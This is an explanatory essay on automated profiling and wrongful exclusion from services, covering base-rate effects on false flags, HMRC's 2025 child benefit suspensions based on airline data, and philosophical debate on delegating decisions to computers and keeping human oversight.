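# Automated exclusion, recourse and the difficulty of putting wrongful decisions right

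## Profiles, automated decisions and exclusion from services

Governments and companies use profiles to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a place on the voting roll or a seat on a plane. A profile is a set of recorded or inferred traits that sorts a person into a category or gives them a score. If the profile suggests that somebody may be ineligible or a risk, the system flags the case before anyone has established whether the suspicion is true. This may lead to an exclusion, which is the refusal, suspension or withdrawal of a service or status. The exclusion is wrongful if valid rules, correctly applied to the true facts, would not have produced it.

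Officials with paper files also excluded people wrongly, but a claimant could at least argue with the person across the counter, who often had the power to change the result. Profiling therefore raises the questions of what an excluded person loses when no official decides the case, and how much anyone can put right once everyone accepts that the exclusion was a mistake. A clerk can correct a record in a minute, but the correction does not undo an eviction or rerun an election.

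### From a record to a refusal

In an invented case, Ines works in a hospital laundry and earns €1,500 a month. Her city pays her a housing allowance, which is for tenants who earn less than €2,000 a month. In March she takes a job at another laundry for the same wage and moves to a flat nearer the new job. Her old employer forgets to close her payroll record.

The city's computer first gathers Ines's application, the register of tenancies and a monthly payroll file from the tax office. It matches the payroll file to her claim by name and date of birth, and the file now shows two wages, €3,000 in all. Then it scores the claim. The city gives points for traits that were associated with overpayment in earlier years, and Ines gets 50 for a gap between declared and recorded income and 25 for a recent change of address. The city treats any claim above 70 points as suspect, so the computer flags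 hers, which has 75. The payment program holds back the April allowance of every flagged tenant until proof of income arrives, but the letter asking Ines for that proof goes to her old flat.

The city's system worked as designed. The program joined the right records and added up the points correctly. The only false fact came from another organisation's file, and every later step relied on it. Ines sees only that the money has not come. The outcome also depended on where people had set the threshold and what they had decided a flag would trigger, long before she applied. The city could have had each flag prompt a phone call.

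Some agencies have treated a flag as if it were a finding. *Risky business*, an article by Stevens for the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, described claimants who went without benefit for months after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, flagged them as a high fraud risk.

### Rules, matches, scores and models

The invented city used a match and a score together. Agencies also use simpler and more complicated tools, and the type of tool affects where errors come from.

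The simplest automated decisions apply a fixed rule written in advance. New Zealand requires people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once a year, and payments "automatically stop on the due date" if the form has not come back, according to Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances*. In September 2026 the Ministry of Social Development admitted, in its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments*, that it had suspended payments to 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 on supplementary payments because its staff had fallen behind with the paperwork. Some of these people had done everything asked of them. The ministry had expected a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and each change meant more work for staff.

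The same review found that 16,270 pensioners and veterans lost a winter heating payment because the ministry had left an exemption out of the legislation. Staff and clients raised the problem for three months and were told that the system was working as the law intended, according to Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. These cases do not fit neatly into the definition of a wrongful exclusion, because the computer correctly applied the law as enacted to the true facts and the mistake was in the law. The ministry still treated the people affected as wronged and paid the arrears.

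A data match compares records that different bodies hold on the same person and flags discrepancies. The largest current example is SAVE, a US Department of Homeland Security tool that was once used mainly to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. In 2025 the department added Social Security data and let states check their voter rolls against it in bulk. SAVE first checks the citizenship entry in a voter's Social Security record and, if that doesn't show the voter is a citizen, searches other federal databases. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they naturalise, so the entry can be out of date. The Texas Tribune and the newsroom ProPublica found that Missouri told its counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before the state had checked the flags. The second person on Boone County's list was a man whom the clerk's own staff had helped to register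 at his naturalisation ceremony.

Texas gave flagged voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. Hanna's *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026) reports that Anthony Nel, a citizen for more than a decade, missed the deadline while waiting for a new passport and temporarily lost his registration. Stale or misread records cause similar harm in other services, including to the 23,000 British families described in Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026).

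A statistical score estimates how a person will behave from how similar people behaved. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, now rates consumers from 100 to 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria, and banks, telephone companies and shops consult the result. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched, and that the agency expected about half of all its customers to be using the new score by the end of 2026. When a match suggests that Ines has two jobs, a telephone call would settle whether she does. But a credit score can be wrong about an applicant even when every entry is true, because some people with poor scores would have repaid.

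A machine-learning model also predicts from past cases, but a program finds the pattern in them, which may be too complex for anyone to apply by hand. DWP uses one to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to people still waiting for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests. It uses data from the new claim to estimate the probability of fraud, and an official approves or declines the requests with a high probability. SCHUFA's customers can recalculate their points, but DWP withholds the architecture of its model and the details of its training data.

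DWP publishes some results. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers a year in which the department paid 1.4 million advances. The model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, and was right less often about those groups. DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for them and decided to retrain it, but kept using it in the meantime.

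### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is a flag on somebody who is eligible. The proportion of a system's flags that are false positives depends on the system's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of ineligible people in the whole group. Readers new to this usually underestimate the base rate's effect.

Suppose that 2% of 100,000 claimants are ineligible. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else.

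| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flags, 4,900 (73%) are wrong. The test still classifies 94.9% of all claimants correctly, so an agency could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Most flags are wrong because eligible people outnumber ineligible people by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among eligible people produces more flags than a high detection rate among ineligible people.

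In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of ineligible people the test catches and f the share of eligible people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are wrong is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]. With a base rate of 20% instead of 2%, the same test would flag 18,000 ineligible and 4,000 eligible people, and only 18% of its flags would be wrong. Judging how far to trust a test's flags therefore requires knowing the base rate as well as the test's accuracy.

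A base rate of 2% is realistic for benefits. The British government put benefit fraud at 2.2% in October 2026, in the written answer *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), though that rate measures money rather than people, so it matches the example only roughly. Noncitizens are far rarer among registered voters. Seven American states with about 35 million voters in total reported some 4,200 SAVE flags, or roughly 0.01%. With that many voters, a tool that misjudged one citizen in 10,000 would produce about 3,500 wrong flags. The Washington Times (2026) reported that SAVE's accuracy in manual reviews fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that this drop meant thousands more citizens had to reaffirm their status.

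The share of SAVE flags that were wrong varies widely from place to place. After Missouri revised its lists in January 2026, St. Louis County's fell from 691 names to 133, a drop of about 81%, and Boone County's fell from 74 to 33, about 55%. In the Texas counties that The Texas Tribune surveyed, a little over 5% of flagged voters turned out to be citizens, which is a minimum because it leaves out citizens who never answered the letter. Missouri had also searched only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to doubt. That group presumably included many naturalised citizens, whose records SAVE handled worst.

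Flags are still useful. In the worked example, officials who checked the 6,700 flagged claimants would find 1,800 ineligible people, and they would have to check about 90,000 claimants at random to find as many. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The department once made every new Universal Credit claimant attend an interview before it would pay an advance, so better targeting helps honest claimants too. Even so, if 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, only 6% of the requests flagged by a model three times as good would be. Reviews of existing claims find problems more often, but most still find none. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, which describes the department's trial of a model to choose which claims to review, cites Administrative Fairness Lab figures that 21%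 of reviews turn up a payment error.

A flag often justifies reviewing a case but not refusing it. The harm from a false positive depends on whether the check comes before or after the exclusion. DWP found that advances flagged and then approved by an official arrived a median of one day later than those approved automatically. In Missouri, flagged voters could not vote until the state had corrected its lists, which took about two months.

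### Deciding and advising

Agencies often reply that the computer excludes nobody, because it only produces recommendations and a person decides. Whether that is true depends on what the person does with the recommendations.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the European Union's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets a loan. The case began after a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the agency had judged her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score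 was low. It had also recognised that if the agency was not treated as making a decision, it would not owe the woman an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score had been produced.

In *We may challenge consequential decisions*, Privacy International says that human intervention counts only if the person intervening can critically assess how the system reached its recommendation and has the authority to decide against it. British law has moved towards a similar test. Since February 2026, section 50A of the Data Protection Act (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018), which governs police and other law-enforcement bodies, has classed a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection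 regulator, is consulting on guidance to the parallel provision for other organisations. Under any of these tests, a decision that an official signs without examining it is automated.

Suppose Ines's city hires an official to confirm each flag before the allowance stops, and he confirms them all. The city will exclude exactly the people it excluded before. His perfect agreement does not prove that he is careless, since a careful official would also agree with a system that made no mistakes. It becomes damning once the error rate is known. In the example of the 100,000 claimants, an official who looked properly into each flag would throw out nearly three in four, so one who upheld nearly all of them could not have been looking. (Whether he should also be free to depart from a rule that fits a case badly is a matter of official discretion.)

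DWP has a partial safeguard. It mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen ones, shows the official no risk rating and does not reveal which requests the model picked. The official therefore cannot defer to a score, although he may still suspect every request he receives. The department relies on this human step when it describes its systems in public. Its October 2026 answer to Parliament stated that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" makes this consistent with running a model that sends requests to an official because they look fraudulent. The claimant waits just as long whether the referral is direct or goes through an official.

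Human involvement is often weaker elsewhere. In May 2026 the ICO noted evidence in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its inquiries among more than 30 employers found that firms often relied solely on automated recruitment tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026).

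## British child benefit payments stopped on the strength of travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for almost 24,000 families in the autumn of 2025 because it suspected from airline records that they had emigrated. HMRC, too, maintains that people, not computers, made the decisions. By July 2026 it accepted that about 14,400 of the families were entitled to the money.

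In 2026–27, child benefit is worth £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. About 6.9 million families receive it. Broadly, a claimant must live in the UK and be responsible for a child. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so the payments continue if the family moves abroad and nobody tells HMRC. HMRC put all overpayments of child benefit at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and emigration is one of the common causes, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation of the scheme by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

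### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines send it before each international flight. For the pilot, HMRC gave it the names, dates of birth and addresses of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office told HMRC that 4,262 of them appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It also warned that travel records could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

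Experienced compliance officers then looked these people up in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax from wages. If someone had kept working in Britain during or after the supposed absence, the officers dropped the case and the payments continued. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches. Other checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed 79 more. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 as soon as it opened an enquiry, asked them by letter for proof that they lived in the UK, and ended the claims of those who did not reply.

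HMRC judged 2,245 of the 3,656 families (61%) ineligible. Its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time, so it considered the pilot a success and took the result as support for suspending payments before questioning families. But the other 1,411 families, nearly four in ten, temporarily lost money they were entitled to, even with the payroll check in place. Before the wider rollout, HMRC assessed the effect on such families as a "small additional administrational burden".

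The pilot looked even better at first. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* put the number of people removed at 2,600. The later figure is about 14% lower, and The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants overturned the same share of the pilot's "ineligible" decisions on appeal.

### Why HMRC dropped the payroll check

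HMRC had planned to run the full scheme with staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing, because they knew compliance work. They were not free in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes some judgment, because a pension from a former employer can appear alongside wages, and a company director may be on a British payroll while living abroad. HMRC thought this too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, by which time the payments would have stopped.

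Nobody formally assessed how the change would affect claimants, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. HMRC did not mention the change to the cross-government board that was then using the pilot's results to decide whether to approve wider use of the data. When MPs asked about the change in January 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said the aim had been to "streamline the process", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He did not mention the staff shortage that HMRC later told auditors was the main reason for the change.

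The search period also changed by accident. The Home Office looked for absences in the previous 12 months during the pilot but in the previous five years for the rollout, and HMRC noticed only after the letters had started going out.

The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week and reached 5,240 in the week of 20 October. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff took each decision to suspend. It is hard to see what that person could have examined. Without the payroll check, the remaining early checks were for claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit, were already under enquiry or worked abroad for the Crown. None of these would reveal that an ordinary family had come home from holiday, and together they removed only 5% of the 40,537 matches that the Home Office supplied. In the remaining cases, the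 match determined the suspension, even though a member of staff carried it out. Under the tests of human involvement that courts and regulators have been developing, those suspensions look automated. Later decisions were different, at least for people who replied, because officials then weighed their evidence.

### How residents came to look like emigrants

The Home Office was looking for people who had left the country and not come back. A family living in Britain could fit that description if the data recorded a departure that never happened or omitted their return.

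Airlines send passenger details before travel, so the data include people who booked and then stayed at home. One family was flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. <br>

Another was a mother who never checked in because she was in hospital with sepsis, as The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* reported.

Missing returns were a particular problem in Northern Ireland. Many people there use Dublin airport, in the Republic of Ireland, and drive home across an open land border. The Home Office has no data from Dublin, so a family that flew out of Belfast and back into Dublin seemed never to have returned. The same could happen to anyone who flew out of Britain and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because the rollout used only flight data.

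HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and eventually found 744 of those claimants (90%) eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, which may have been too few for anyone to spot the pattern. But Northern Ireland accounts for little of the overall error. Without it, the share of closed cases that HMRC found ineligible would rise only from 39% to 40%.

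The missing payroll check explains more of the wrongful suspensions, but still less than half. Once restored, the check cleared 5,327 people, or 37% of those HMRC has since accepted as eligible. The other 9,000 or so had no payroll record that would have cleared them, perhaps because they were self-employed or not working. HMRC would have stopped their money even if it had kept the check, because it suspended payments before asking any questions.

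### What claimants had to prove

Some people who move from Britain to the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours) can keep their child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify them, so it sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions to everyone whose flight had gone to one of those countries, whatever their nationality. Thirty-two of the questions were about the claimant and the child, 27 about the claimant's partner, and 14 about whether the family was habitually resident. HMRC cannot say how many people received this version, but believes that most did. Claimants who had flown elsewhere got 18 questions.

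HMRC gave people a month to reply with three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school or nursery, a summary of medical records, and tickets or bookings showing when the family had left and re-entered the UK. Parents who had never boarded the plane had no such tickets to send. HMRC did not consult its own specialists in writing to the public or test the long form before using it.

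HMRC stopped payments before hearing from claimants, partly to get them to respond. In an internal document, it justified this as "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout between August 2025 and February 2026.

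### Why the number of eligible families fell

In an early public statement, reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*, HMRC said it was confident that most of its suspensions were correct. In January 2026 Marks told MPs that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (71%) were eligible and only 1,109 were confirmed as ineligible. In March he reported 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible. Marks (2026), a September letter to the Treasury Committee, gives the latest count and restates the figures for earlier months.

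| HMRC's count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, January version | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| End of December 2025, September version | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

It would be natural to suspect that HMRC had changed its mind about thousands of families. It seems instead to have miscounted. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, explains that HMRC had wrongly included cases that its staff had assessed for risk but never opened. The arithmetic fits. January's 5,637 open cases are exactly what remains after subtracting the other two figures from 23,794. If some 4,200 of the "eligible" people were never among the 23,794, then HMRC had understated the open cases by about the same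 number, and the September version does move roughly that many from one column to the other. Marks told the committee that the revision had not affected any customers. (The explanation does not account for a separate correction to the Northern Irish total, which HMRC had first given as 346. Counting too many cases cannot have made that figure too low.)

The larger change came between the end of December and February, when the number of open cases fell by 9,500 and the number of ineligible claimants rose by 8,600. About nine in ten of the cases still open at the new year therefore ended with the claimant being found ineligible.

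Many of these people had not replied. In January Marks described the open cases as claimants who had not responded to calls or letters and whom HMRC "deemed to have left the country". The National Audit Office likewise says that HMRC's process was to end the payments of anyone who did not respond. HMRC's tables do not separate people who did not reply from those whose evidence it examined and rejected, so the exact number is unknown, but the timing suggests that those who did not reply make up most of the 9,300.

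Silence is some evidence that a family has emigrated, but people still in Britain may also fail to reply. A family in Canada may never see a letter sent to its old British address, whereas a family in Leeds whose payments have stopped has a good reason to ring up. But the family in Leeds may have moved house, like Ines in the invented example, or given up on the form. Appeals in the pilot show that some people classed as "ineligible" were entitled after all, and the appeal figures cover only those who appealed. In the rollout, the number of claimants classed as ineligible has fallen by about 300 since March as people have asked HMRC to reconsider.

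"Ineligible" therefore means that HMRC ended the claim and the claimant has so far not had the decision reversed. The family may not have been living abroad, and even if they were, they may not have lied, since most overpayments of child benefit arise because people fail to report a change. HMRC may still ask claimants labelled ineligible to repay what it believes it overpaid.

Some of the 14,400 people classed as eligible may not have been entitled, although nobody has estimated how many. From late October HMRC let people confirm their entitlement by telephone without documents. It also brought back the payroll check in a simpler form that tended to favour the claimant. HMRC thinks these changes explain why it found a smaller share of people ineligible than in the pilot.

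HMRC counted about 9,500 ineligible claimants in April. The National Audit Office counted 9,010 because it treated 507 cases under reconsideration as unresolved. Its press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments. That number appears to leave out the 5,327 whom payroll records cleared, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

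### Getting the money back

HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls rose and journalists and MPs began asking questions, although its complaint figures had not changed. On 29 October it decided to restore the payroll check, and by 14 November it had run the check on every open case, according to a written answer published by UK Parliament. Where the records showed continuing work in Britain, HMRC restarted the payments and paid the arrears without the claimant having to do anything. It also apologised, set up a dedicated telephone team and gave people four more weeks to send evidence.

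Once HMRC decided to put the mistakes right, it did so quickly for the families whom payroll records could clear. The average wait is unknown because HMRC does not hold data on how long it took to reinstate payments, but its monthly counts give a rough idea. HMRC opened the last of these enquiries at the end of October, so the 1,600 or so people it now accepts as eligible who were still waiting at the end of December had waited at least two months. Some 700 of them were still not on its eligible list in February.

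Arrears replace the missed payments but do not make up for the harm of going without them. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63 each. They were about one in 280 of those whose payments it had wrongly suspended. HMRC cited the low total and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. But compensation mostly followed from complaints, so the two figures are close to being one piece of evidence. Parents who had just got their money back after weeks of telephone calls also may not have wanted to start another claim.

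### The scheme since March 2026

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, at first with only 50 new enquiries a week. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. Staff check payroll records first. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel crossings in its matching, and HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to the Republic and cases where the child was born after the absence. The initial form has 15 questions. HMRC asks for bank statements and travel documents but no longer for letters from schools and doctors. Claimants can send their evidence online and can declare that they did not travel as planned, an option advice groups had asked for.

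By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, of which almost half ended in a finding of ineligibility. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the total behind the 39% includes 5,327 people cleared by payroll records, and HMRC now removes such people before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the figure for the first rollout is about 51%. On these early results, the other changes have not made the enquiries any more accurate. The share found ineligible may still rise, because HMRC leaves the cases of people who do not reply until last. In the first rollout, the share rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

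The change in timing has helped families more than any change in accuracy. An eligible parent who answers within the month now keeps receiving payments throughout. Marks does not say how many eligible people have missed the deadline and lost their payments.

HMRC has a reasonable case for continuing. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and it had no other reliable way of finding claimants who had left without telling it. The alternative it considered, asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time, would have troubled millions of people instead of fewer than 1%. New Zealand's trouble with yearly confirmations suggests that this would also have led to wrongful suspensions. The audit office concluded that HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods, but found that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown,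 who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the method promising but the rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. His committee opened its own inquiry and invited evidence until 3 July 2026 (Public Accounts Committee, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

The £60 million figure should be treated with some caution. It comes to about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, or four and a half years of payments for one child, so it presumably includes payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have kept making for years. It also assumes that everyone counted as ineligible was ineligible. If a family that never replied was living in Britain all along, HMRC is underpaying that family rather than saving money. HMRC has also not yet worked out what it cost to correct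 the wrongful decisions.

Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is talking to the Home Office about searching a longer period for absences. This time HMRC proposes to leave out absences that ended before the family's claim began.

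## What is handed over when a computer decides in place of an official

HMRC says that a member of staff took every decision to stop a family's child benefit. It can say so because "taking a decision" covers several things, and an agency can hand over some of them while keeping others. The philosopher James Moor separated them in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), where he asked which decisions people may give to a machine. His distinctions also help to show what an agency hands over when a profiling system starts to settle its cases.

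### The ability to decide and the power to decide

In a narrow sense, making a decision means selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In a broad sense, it includes finding out what the options are and weighing them. Moor thought computers could do both. His example was a checkers program by A. L. Samuel, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and adjusted the formula as it played more games, until it beat a champion. A person could play by the same formula, only more slowly, and nobody would deny that the person was deciding. Deciding doesn't have to be conscious either, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

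Delegating a decision means giving someone or something else the power to settle it, whether or not the delegate is good at it. Moor distinguished this power from the ability to decide. Many people may be able to make an American president's decisions, but only the president has the power to, and that power comes from the office. Moor argued that people confuse the two when they object that a computer decides nothing because its users do the deciding. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. An agency can use a computer in the same way. Moor added that whoever delegates this power also delegates control.

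HMRC's staff kept the formal authority to suspend payments. But power in Moor's sense also involves being in the right situation to decide, and staff who had only the match to go on were not in that situation. An agency can delegate a decision this way without announcing it, and perhaps without noticing.

Before an agency delegates decisions, it ought to know whether the delegate can make them competently. Moor described two kinds of evidence, the record of past decisions and the reasons given for them. How much each matters depends on the standard for judging the decisions. When the standard is clear, every decision is either correct or incorrect, so it hardly matters if a bettor who regularly picks the winning horse cannot say how. Nobody can count the correct decisions under a fuzzy standard, as when a professor grades essays, so one has to examine the reasons. Moor thought computers could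 show competence in this way too. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

Even when the standard seems fairly clear, such as whether a family claiming child benefit lives in Britain, a record of past decisions is useful only if somebody finds out which ones were right. HMRC counted families that never replied as ineligible, so it would learn of a mistake only if the family got in touch. Moor said that where the record is missing or untrustworthy, the reasons for a decision matter even under a clear standard. This applies to most exclusions, because agencies rarely hear about wrongful ones that nobody challenges.

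He also warned against crediting a computer with more than it has done. A company might announce that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff when the computer has only listed the least senior fifth of its staff. The Home Office's search likewise produced a list of people with no recorded return, and HMRC had decided what should happen to them.

### Weizenbaum's objection

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that some judgements must never be left to computers, however capable they were. In a passage that Moor quotes, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He regarded computers as outsiders to human affairs, as people can be to another culture, and concluded that their grounds for deciding could never suit the context.

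Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. There may be good reasons not to let an outsider decide, but an informed outsider can still decide well. For example, a computer cannot get a bacterial infection, but it may be very good at choosing the treatment for one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum did not say whether "bases" meant the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. A computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Whether any computer will do so is an empirical question, which Weizenbaum had tried to settle in advance.

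This is convincing as an argument about competence. It also fits much of what went wrong at HMRC, whose data did not show that a family had come home through Dublin. HMRC could fill some of those gaps by adding records, but no database recorded the seizure that kept one child's family off their flight. Only the parents could report it, so an outsider must sometimes ask the people affected in order to be properly informed.

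Weizenbaum also claimed that computers ought not to be given such tasks even where they would decide correctly, a point Moor hardly addresses in his reply. This claim is about who may judge a person, so better information would not settle it. Defenders of a right to a human decision have since given it a firmer basis.

### Three dubious maxims and a car without a steering wheel

Even a competent computer might be the wrong choice to make a decision. Moor considered three general rules for limiting computers' role in decisions and called all of them dubious, because he could describe cases in which breaking them would have better results.

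The first maxim, that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, is too broad. It rightly rules out a computer choosing which shoe someone puts on first, which would be an absurd intrusion. But it would also rule out using a computer that could diagnose illness far better than any doctor, even though the lives saved would outweigh people's wish to make the diagnosis themselves.

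The second is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor objected that some work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it justifies some loss of quality. This exception needs care in a benefits office, because claimants would suffer the worse decisions so that staff could avoid boring work.

The third maxim, that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override, seemed to Moor the most reasonable. As a counterexample, he imagined a society in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers drive far more safely, and the accident rate soars whenever people override the computer. In that society, there would be a persuasive moral case for making it practically impossible to override the car.

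The example is a good objection to a rule that allows no exceptions. It is doubtful that it also justifies an exclusion that no official can set aside, because it depends on facts about driving. A driver who grabs the wheel has a second or two to think and may have less information than the car's computer. An official reviewing a benefit claim can take a week and telephone the claimant, who knows things that are not in any record. Payments can also continue during an enquiry, whereas a car cannot stop in the middle of a motorway while someone investigates. Crashes are hard to miss, so the society in the example could find out that overrides made driving more dangerous. An agency that allowed no overrides would struggle to find out how many eligible people it had excluded.

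Moor's example depends on the assumption that overriding the computer makes the results worse. HMRC has so far reversed about 60% of its child benefit suspensions. Some of those reversals may have been mistakes, but implausibly many would have to be mistakes for a system that nobody could overrule to have served the families better.

Part of the argument does apply to benefits agencies. Some studies suggest that officials make statistical predictions less accurate when they override them, and where that is true an agency has a reason to restrict overrides. But it need not restrict them in both directions. In Moor's example, human intervention puts people in danger. The nearest equivalent in a benefits office is an official stopping a payment on a hunch after the system has cleared it. An agency could forbid that and still let officials restore payments that the system had stopped. It would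 lose some money to ineligible people who persuaded officials to restore their payments, and it would have to weigh that loss against the hardship it prevented.

### Deferring to a better decider

People who cannot override one of Moor's cars mid-journey could still vote to take all of them off the road. Moor insisted that people remain responsible for what they delegate, since nobody can sue a computer. They have to keep asking how anyone has shown that the computer is competent, and why it should decide instead of a person. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

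The philosopher Arthur Kuflik argued in *Computers in control* (1999) that a person can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, only if she keeps "background-oversight" responsibility. She must be prepared to check from time to time that the expert is still doing what she authorised, and to withdraw that authority if necessary.

Background oversight demands a lot of an agency. Kuflik warned that if people rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs, they magnify their own fallibility. HMRC lost touch in roughly this way between its pilot and its rollout. In the pilot, experienced officers checked payroll records before stopping anyone's money, but the temporary staff who followed them lacked the experience to do so, and no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. HMRC did eventually exercise oversight when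 it decided in late October 2025, less than three months after the rollout began, to bring back the payroll check.

Oversight of that kind protects future claimants, but it does not by itself help a family whose money stopped in September and who need someone to look at their case. The two kinds of review also depend on each other, since HMRC learned of the problem partly through calls from families. An agency that gives excluded people nobody to ring also makes its own system harder to supervise.

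Kuflik thought people should do some things themselves, such as choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword, even if a computer would do them more reliably. Deciding a claim for housing allowance is not one of these things, because the claimant was never going to decide it and the official loses nothing important by not deciding it. So if handing over the decision is wrong, it must be because of what happens to the claimant.

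### Values that come with the program

Moor's one permanent limit was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which should take priority. These goals include promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking the truth. He thought this limit would exclude very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. Within those goals, in his view, people should judge a computer's decisions by their consequences.

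The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that values are too closely intertwined with computer decision-making for people to choose the values and leave only the rest to the machine.

A small calculation supports her. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, a test flagged 1,800 ineligible people and 4,900 eligible ones. Suppose the agency stops every flagged payment. Counting only these two harms, it can justify this only if it regards a wrongful exclusion as less than 37% as bad as a wrongful payment (1,800 ÷ 4,900). More generally, if a wrongful exclusion is r times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should stop a payment only when the probability that the claimant is ineligible exceeds r / (1 + r). If r is 10, that probability must exceed about 91%. Any threshold for stopping payments implies some value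 of r, even if nobody at the agency has discussed one.

Moor could reply that the computer has not chosen r, because the people who set the threshold chose it. That is right for a simple points system, and the remedy is to make them choose it openly. The reply is weaker for machine learning. Developers may accept a standard setting that treats both kinds of error as equally bad, or train the model on cases that officials selected for investigation according to their own priorities. Values then enter the decision without anyone having chosen them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models, whose values come from training and from companies' design decisions, and points out that users may take their advice for neutral information.

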